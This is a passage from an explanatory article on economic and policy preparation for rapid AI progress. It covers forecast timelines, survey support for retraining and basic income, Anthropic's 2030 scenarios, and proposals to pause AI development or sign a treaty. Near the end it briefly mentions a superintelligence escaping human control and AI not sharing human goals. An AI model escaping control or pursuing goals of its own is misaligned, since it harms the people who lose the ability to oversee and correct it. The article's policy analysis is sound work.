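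Such triggers work only if people agree on how to measure them. Suppose a "multiweek" project means 80 hours of human work, and AI's time horizon doubles every four months. AI would reach 80 hours in about March 2027 if we start from the estimate of 26.7 hours for September 2026, but not until the summer of 2029 if we start from Naam's estimate of 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI.

### When preparing is worth the cost

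A simple example, with invented numbers, shows why people can disagree about the date and still choose the same action. Suppose that preparing for a disruption costs 0.1% of GDP a year, and that being unprepared would cost 2% of GDP in the year it happens. Preparing pays if

yearly chance of disruption × 2% > 0.1%

which is true when the yearly chance is above 5%. Someone who puts it at 10% and someone who puts it at 50% should both prepare.

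If a real forecast gives an event a probability *P* of happening within *n* years, the rough chance per year is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*), assuming it is the same every year. The table applies this formula to three forecasts from mid- and late 2026 and compares measures with different costs. It treats the arrival of the forecast AI as the disruption, although the forecasts define that AI differently.

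| Forecaster | Forecast | Yearly chance | Costs 0.02% of GDP (pays above 1%) | Costs 0.1% (pays above 5%) | Costs 0.4% (pays above 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Over 50% before 2029 | Over 28% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ege Erdil | About 20% before 2029 | 10% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Median LEAP expert | About 20% by 2039 | 1.7% | Yes | No | No |

Kokotajlo, Erdil and the LEAP expert should all support the cheapest measure, perhaps better statistics or a law drafted in advance. Kokotajlo and Erdil should also both support the 0.1% programme, even though their median dates are more than a decade apart. The LEAP expert should support it too if being unprepared would cost 6% of GDP instead of 2%. Only Kokotajlo should support the most expensive measure.

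The example assumes that preparation prevents the entire loss. If preparation prevents only half, the thresholds double. The example also assumes that a government can stop paying whenever it likes. When a measure is hard to reverse, it can be better to wait for more evidence, so the chance of disruption has to be higher to justify acting now. But some preparations take years to work, and waiting too long rules them out.

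### What economists and the public support

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public also asked about six policies. The table shows four of them.

| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining: up to $25,000 a year for two years for displaced workers | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Unemployment insurance: 75% of previous salary for up to 18 months | 62.3% | 64.0% |
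| Universal basic income: $1,000 a month for every adult | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Job guarantee: at least $15 an hour for any adult who wants work | 13.7% | 57.1% |

Economists liked the job guarantee least of all the policies, even though they expected it to do the most to keep people in the labour force. They were almost evenly divided on a basic income, with 38.2% opposed. The median economist thought a basic income would lower the share of adults working or looking for work by two percentage points, and many disliked the 15% sales tax that would pay for it.

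Retraining makes sense if change is gradual, but it is poorly suited to the survey's rapid scenario. In that scenario, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal, clerical worker and customer service agent by 2030, and robots can help in any home or factory. A worker who starts a two-year course in 2027 could finish it just before AI becomes able to do the new job. Several economists also wrote that AI might advance faster than people can retrain.

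The respondents may have been consistent. The survey asked whether they supported each policy without specifying a scenario, and economists gave rapid progress only a 14% chance on average. Even if rapid progress happened, the median economist expected unemployment of only 6% in 2030, which would leave plenty of jobs to retrain for. So retraining fits the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario much better than it fits the technology the scenario describes. They also expected retraining to raise the share of adults in the labour force by only about one percentage point in 2030. In the same scenario, they expected that share to fall by more than seven points by 2050.

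Anthropic's framework calls the evidence on traditional government retraining mixed, but cites significant income gains from shorter courses linked to particular employers. Wage insurance may be a safer investment. It temporarily tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. The Forecasting Research Institute's paper cites an American study in which wage insurance shortened unemployment by about four months, raised workers' total earnings by more than $18,000 and paid for itself. Older studies from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. If the American result holds up, wage insurance would be worth having even if AI displaced few people.

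### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues built their "modest", "substantial" and "extreme" scenarios for Anthropic's research institute. Anthropic also surveyed 10,980 American adults. Their typical answers about AI implied something close to the substantial scenario, while about one in ten held views that implied the extreme one.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives GDP and labour's share of it in each scenario. Multiplying the two gives the amount that goes to workers, and the rest goes to owners of capital.

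| Scenario | GDP in 2030 | Income from labour | Income from capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | $20.3 trillion | $13.8 trillion |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | $20.4 trillion | $15.9 trillion |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | $20.1 trillion | $24.3 trillion |

Workers as a group earn almost the same in all three scenarios, and nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital. But in the extreme scenario, pay for office and professional workers is 11.5% lower than it would be without AI, while other workers' pay is 34% higher.

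This is a serious problem for a government that depends on taxing work. Korinek told Sablik that labour provides roughly two-thirds of income and probably more than two-thirds of tax revenue. In the extreme scenario, an unchanged wage tax would raise no more than in the modest one, while far more people would need help. Korinek would first move towards taxing consumption. If human consumption also became a small part of the economy, he would tax the capital behind the AI systems.

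The model leaves out several things that could make the outcome worse or better. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model ignores whether people who lose their jobs can still afford to buy what the economy produces. The model also does not include rapid progress in robotics. Some of the economists who reviewed it thought it underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress, while others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

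Korinek and colleagues find that almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. A government that waited for economic data to show which scenario it was in would therefore have at most about two years to respond before 2030.

### What companies and governments have done

Anthropic's framework, published in June 2026, links policies to the unemployment rate. At around 5%, it recommends wage insurance, training grants and investment accounts that give every American a stake in the economy. At around 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits and support regulation to slow down firms' replacement of workers. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, Anthropic would consider, but doesn't yet endorse, a basic income, public funds that own shares in AI companies, and new taxes on capital, consumption or AI use.

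Unemployment is an easy trigger to understand, but it could prompt action too late. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, about 62% of workers start in office and professional jobs, and nearly one in five of those workers is unemployed by 2030, which is around 11% of the whole workforce. That is far below the roughly 25% of the Great Depression, so it might not trigger the search for new taxes, even though capital income would be about three-quarters higher than in the modest scenario. In *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek also argues that after a few years, weaker demand for labour mainly lowers wages rather than the number of jobs. Anthropic recommends watching wages and labour's share of income but sets no trigger levels for them.

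Some measures that help in a gradual transition could do harm if work disappears for good. Anthropic warns that programmes to return people to jobs may strengthen the link between work and income when society needs to loosen it. Similarly, Korinek (2026) argues in *Transformative AI*, slides for a Bank of England lecture, that steering companies towards technology that uses more labour can be worthwhile while most people live on wages but becomes less useful as labour's role shrinks.

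Other preparations take too long to help if AGI comes soon. The United States has introduced investment accounts that the government funds at birth, and Anthropic wants to make them permanent and extend them to adults. A child born in 2026 will turn 18 in 2044, a year after the end of Korinek's 20-year scenario. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 grows to $2,653 in 20 years but only $1,276 in five.

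Planning seems to be ahead of legislation so far. In June 2026 Anthropic was still calling for basic steps such as faster statistics, modern payment systems and a small government unit to track AI's effects. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought none of the six policies they were asked about was likely to become law by the end of the year. Their median estimates of the probability ranged from less than 1% for a basic income or job guarantee to 15% for a large government programme to speed up AI research.

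Economists have begun to study the options. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) analyse how different combinations of growth, inequality and job loss would affect American government debt. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) of Google DeepMind evaluate eleven policies, partly by how well each would work across different scenarios. Economists who doubt, as Imas does, that AI will soon bring double-digit growth still have reason to prepare.

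Politicians may be reluctant to act while the economy looks healthy. In June, Dario Amodei called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. Yet Anthropic's own economist, Peter McCrory, found no significant effect of AI on the American labour market, and unemployment was 4.2% that month, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### Plans built on short timelines

The AI Futures Project, which expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, prioritizes slowing AI down over adapting to it. In July 2026 it published "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

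The plan depends on the United States and China agreeing to ban runaway intelligence explosions and checking each other's compliance. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor, calls joint regulation with China the plan's "linchpin". In the scenario, American officials fear that China will carry on if the United States slows down alone.

Even under this slowdown, the economy would change far faster than most economists expect. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an economy that roughly doubles every year, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. The plan therefore needs a way to support people without wages at least as much as Korinek's scenarios do. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* reports that Seb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts both the growth and the proposed funding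 from sales of data-centre permits. He also finds central control over computing power and research too heavy-handed. But Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI approvingly called the plan the most accelerationist yet spelled out in detail.

By November the forecasters thought there was much less time. Lifland and colleagues now want AI companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development first, and an international agreement to follow. They believe companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher share human goals, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. In the July scenario, a treaty had to come before 2030. It would now have to come within about a year, which may be why they want companies to act first.

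### Acting too early or too late

For most economic preparation, acting too early does less harm than acting too late. If a government builds a payment system and AGI doesn't arrive until 2060, it has wasted some money but can still use the system in an ordinary recession. If AGI arrives in 2028 and the system doesn't exist, millions of people could wait months for help. A full basic income is an exception, because introducing it decades too early would require a large tax increase and might lead people to stop working while the economy still needed them.

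Timelines matter most when deciding whether to pause AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty to hold back superintelligence, concedes that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets and that inspections could leak sensitive information. If a pause lowered growth by one percentage point a year for five years, the economy would end up about 5% smaller than it would have been without the pause. Someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks it could kill everyone would consider that a small loss, while someone who expects neither would see no benefit in return for it.

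People can worry about catastrophe without expecting explosive growth, however. Jones's models show how bottlenecks could hold back growth for decades, but Korinek told Sablik that Jones has estimated it would be worth spending more than 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. Spending on safety research is also easier to justify to people with late timelines than a pause is, because it doesn't require anyone to stop using or improving AI.

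Supporters of a pause can argue that governments could lift it if it proved unnecessary, while nobody could undo the release of a superintelligence that escaped human control. That is a good reason to accept some risk of acting too early. But a pause may be hard to end once agencies and rivals have adapted to it, and a country that secretly broke the agreement could gain a dangerous lead.

A ban that applied only to runaway intelligence explosions should be easier for sceptics to accept than a general pause. If they are right that no such explosion is coming, the ban would never stop anything, though they would still have to accept inspections and some government control over computing power. Governments could design the inspections and begin negotiating now, but delay the ban until AI passed an agreed threshold. That would be much less burdensome than pausing now, but it would work only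 if the threshold came early enough. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AGI is one to four years away, much of the preparation they recommend could come too late. Kokotajlo and Erdil give different odds but agree that the world needs a workable plan, and Patel adds that if a global treaty may be necessary, the United States should stop antagonising China.
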